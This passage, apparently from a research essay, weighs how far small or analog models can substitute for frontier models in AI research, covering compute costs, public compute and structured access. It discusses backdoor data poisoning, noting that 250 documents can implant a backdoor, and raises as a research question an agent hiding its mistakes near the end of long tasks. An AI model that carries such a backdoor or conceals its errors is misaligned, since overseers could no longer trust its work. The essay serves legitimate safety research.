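Vitenko then translated the vector for larger models, up to one with 235 billion parameters. On a harder set of problems, the vector shortened output by 30% to 35% at all four sizes. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every size. The smallest model has 0.7% as many parameters as the largest, which is within the range proposed for analogs. An experiment on that model alone would have revealed both the shorter output and the loss of accuracy. This is better evidence for the proposal than anything its authors had in 2025, although it concerns answer length, not a safety behaviour.

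All of these methods need access to the large model. Lee's group needed its output weights, while Bonás's group and Vitenko fitted their maps on its activations and tuned the vector's strength on it. If the large model is closed, only its developer can use these methods. Outsiders could find a useful vector in the analog, but they would depend on the developer to try it and report the result, which the proposal does not require.

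The cost estimate also looks too low. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier training budget, and allow 5,700 GPU-hours for the initial training. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Pythia, those hours would cover about 210 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 15 trillion. Training an analog on the same data would therefore take about 70 times as many GPU-hours, or about $5 million at the proposal's hourly price, which a frontier developer could still easily afford.

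Because of data poisoning, it matters whether a small analog trains on all of a frontier model's pretraining data or only a sample. Souly et al. found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested. If a frontier model had picked up a backdoor from its pretraining data, an analog trained on all the same data would probably have it too, and outsiders could search for it in a model they can run. An analog trained on 210 billion of the 15 trillion tokens would see only three or four of the 250 documents and would probably not pick up the backdoor.

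Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that an analog might leak trade secrets or help people misuse AI, and would limit these risks with the size cap, the delay and a security check before release. They also accept that some behaviours may exist only at frontier scale, and call for more research on whether methods transfer.

The terms of release create two further problems. Distillation makes the analog partly a copy of the large model's answers, so researchers could not attribute a similarity between the two models to causes that don't depend on scale. Developers would only have to describe the data in general terms, so outsiders still couldn't trace a behaviour to the texts that produced it.

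### Public compute

Governments can also narrow the gap by giving academics more compute. In early 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues pointed to the US National AI Research Resource and the UK's AI Research Resource as recent attempts. They recommended reserving such compute for work that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability, safety, and models for neglected diseases or under-resourced languages. Public money had already supported some large projects. GENCI, a French public body, helped BigScience's volunteers train BLOOM, and the US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, which provides remote access to open models.

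The pool of 10,000 H100s planned for Swiss universities shows roughly what a national programme can do. At the speed assumed for Pythia, Souly's 72 models would need about 140,000 chip-hours, or 14 hours on the whole pool. In a month, the pool could supply a third of the compute that Llama 3.1 405B took. Supplying Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours would take 2.8 years, by which time newer models would have replaced it at the frontier.

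Many universities share the pool, so a single group would get much less. With 1% of it for a month, a group could do about six times as much computation as the largest Pythia model needed. That is enough for a careful sweep of model sizes up to a few billion parameters, which almost no academic in Khandelwal's survey could have run. Large training runs also need engineers who know how to spread a job over many machines, and Besiroglu and colleagues note that most machine-learning PhD research is done by individuals or small teams.

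More compute doesn't help with questions about a particular closed model. For these, Besiroglu and colleagues recommend outside audits and structured access, in which researchers use a company's model under controlled conditions. OpenAI offered researchers such access to GPT-3, and Meta to its 175-billion-parameter OPT model. But in 2024 there was no standard procedure for deciding who gets access, what they may do or how to prevent misuse.

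### Questions by reach

How much a small study can establish depends mainly on the kind of claim.

| Claim | What a small study can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | settle it | a model can learn to read digits by imitating meaningless outputs |
| A general rule is false | settle it | poisoning does not always require a fixed share of the data |
| A result follows from a derivation | settle it where the assumptions hold | Muon's updates shrink as weight matrices grow |
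| A trend or mechanism continues | make it likely | a thousand poisoned documents would be enough for a 405-billion-parameter model |
| A behaviour needs abilities that small models lack | very little | how an agent acts late in a long task |

A single case is enough to show that an effect is possible or to refute a general rule. A small model can confirm that a student can learn to read digits in this way, though only experiments on larger models can show how often such transfer happens in them. Likewise, Souly's poisoning experiment was enough to refute the fixed-share rule.

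Small studies can't disprove a claim that applies only to large models. The term-frequency effect, for example, was largely missing from the smaller Pythia models. When an effect is missing from a small model, that counts against a claim that the effect occurs in all models, but it is weak evidence about more capable ones.

Derivations extend further in scale because size is a variable in the formula. Moonshot could therefore work out how to correct Muon's updates for a matrix of any shape, but nothing in the formula indicated that Muon would also need weight decay.

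Evidence from trends and mechanisms mostly makes answers likely rather than certain. The same poisoning experiment supports the table's forecast for a 405-billion-parameter model, but the forecast could fail if something changes between 13 and 405 billion parameters. The forecast also doesn't cover whether the backdoor would survive safety training. A small laboratory can therefore settle one question by experiment, find a likely answer to a second, and leave a third open.

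Research on behaviour over long autonomous tasks is the clearest case that needs a large system. Suppose a small model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 50-step task, independently of the other steps. It finishes 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its attempts. A stronger model that completes 99% of steps finishes about 61%. A researcher studying whether an agent hides its mistakes near the end of a project would almost never see the small model get that far. The researcher could start the small model from a half-finished project, but it would be continuing work it hadn't done and might have no mistakes of its own to hide.

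Large open-weight models can carry out some long tasks, so researchers without frontier compute can study some long-task behavior. But AISI's hacking tests suggest that these models lag further behind frontier models on long tasks than on short ones.
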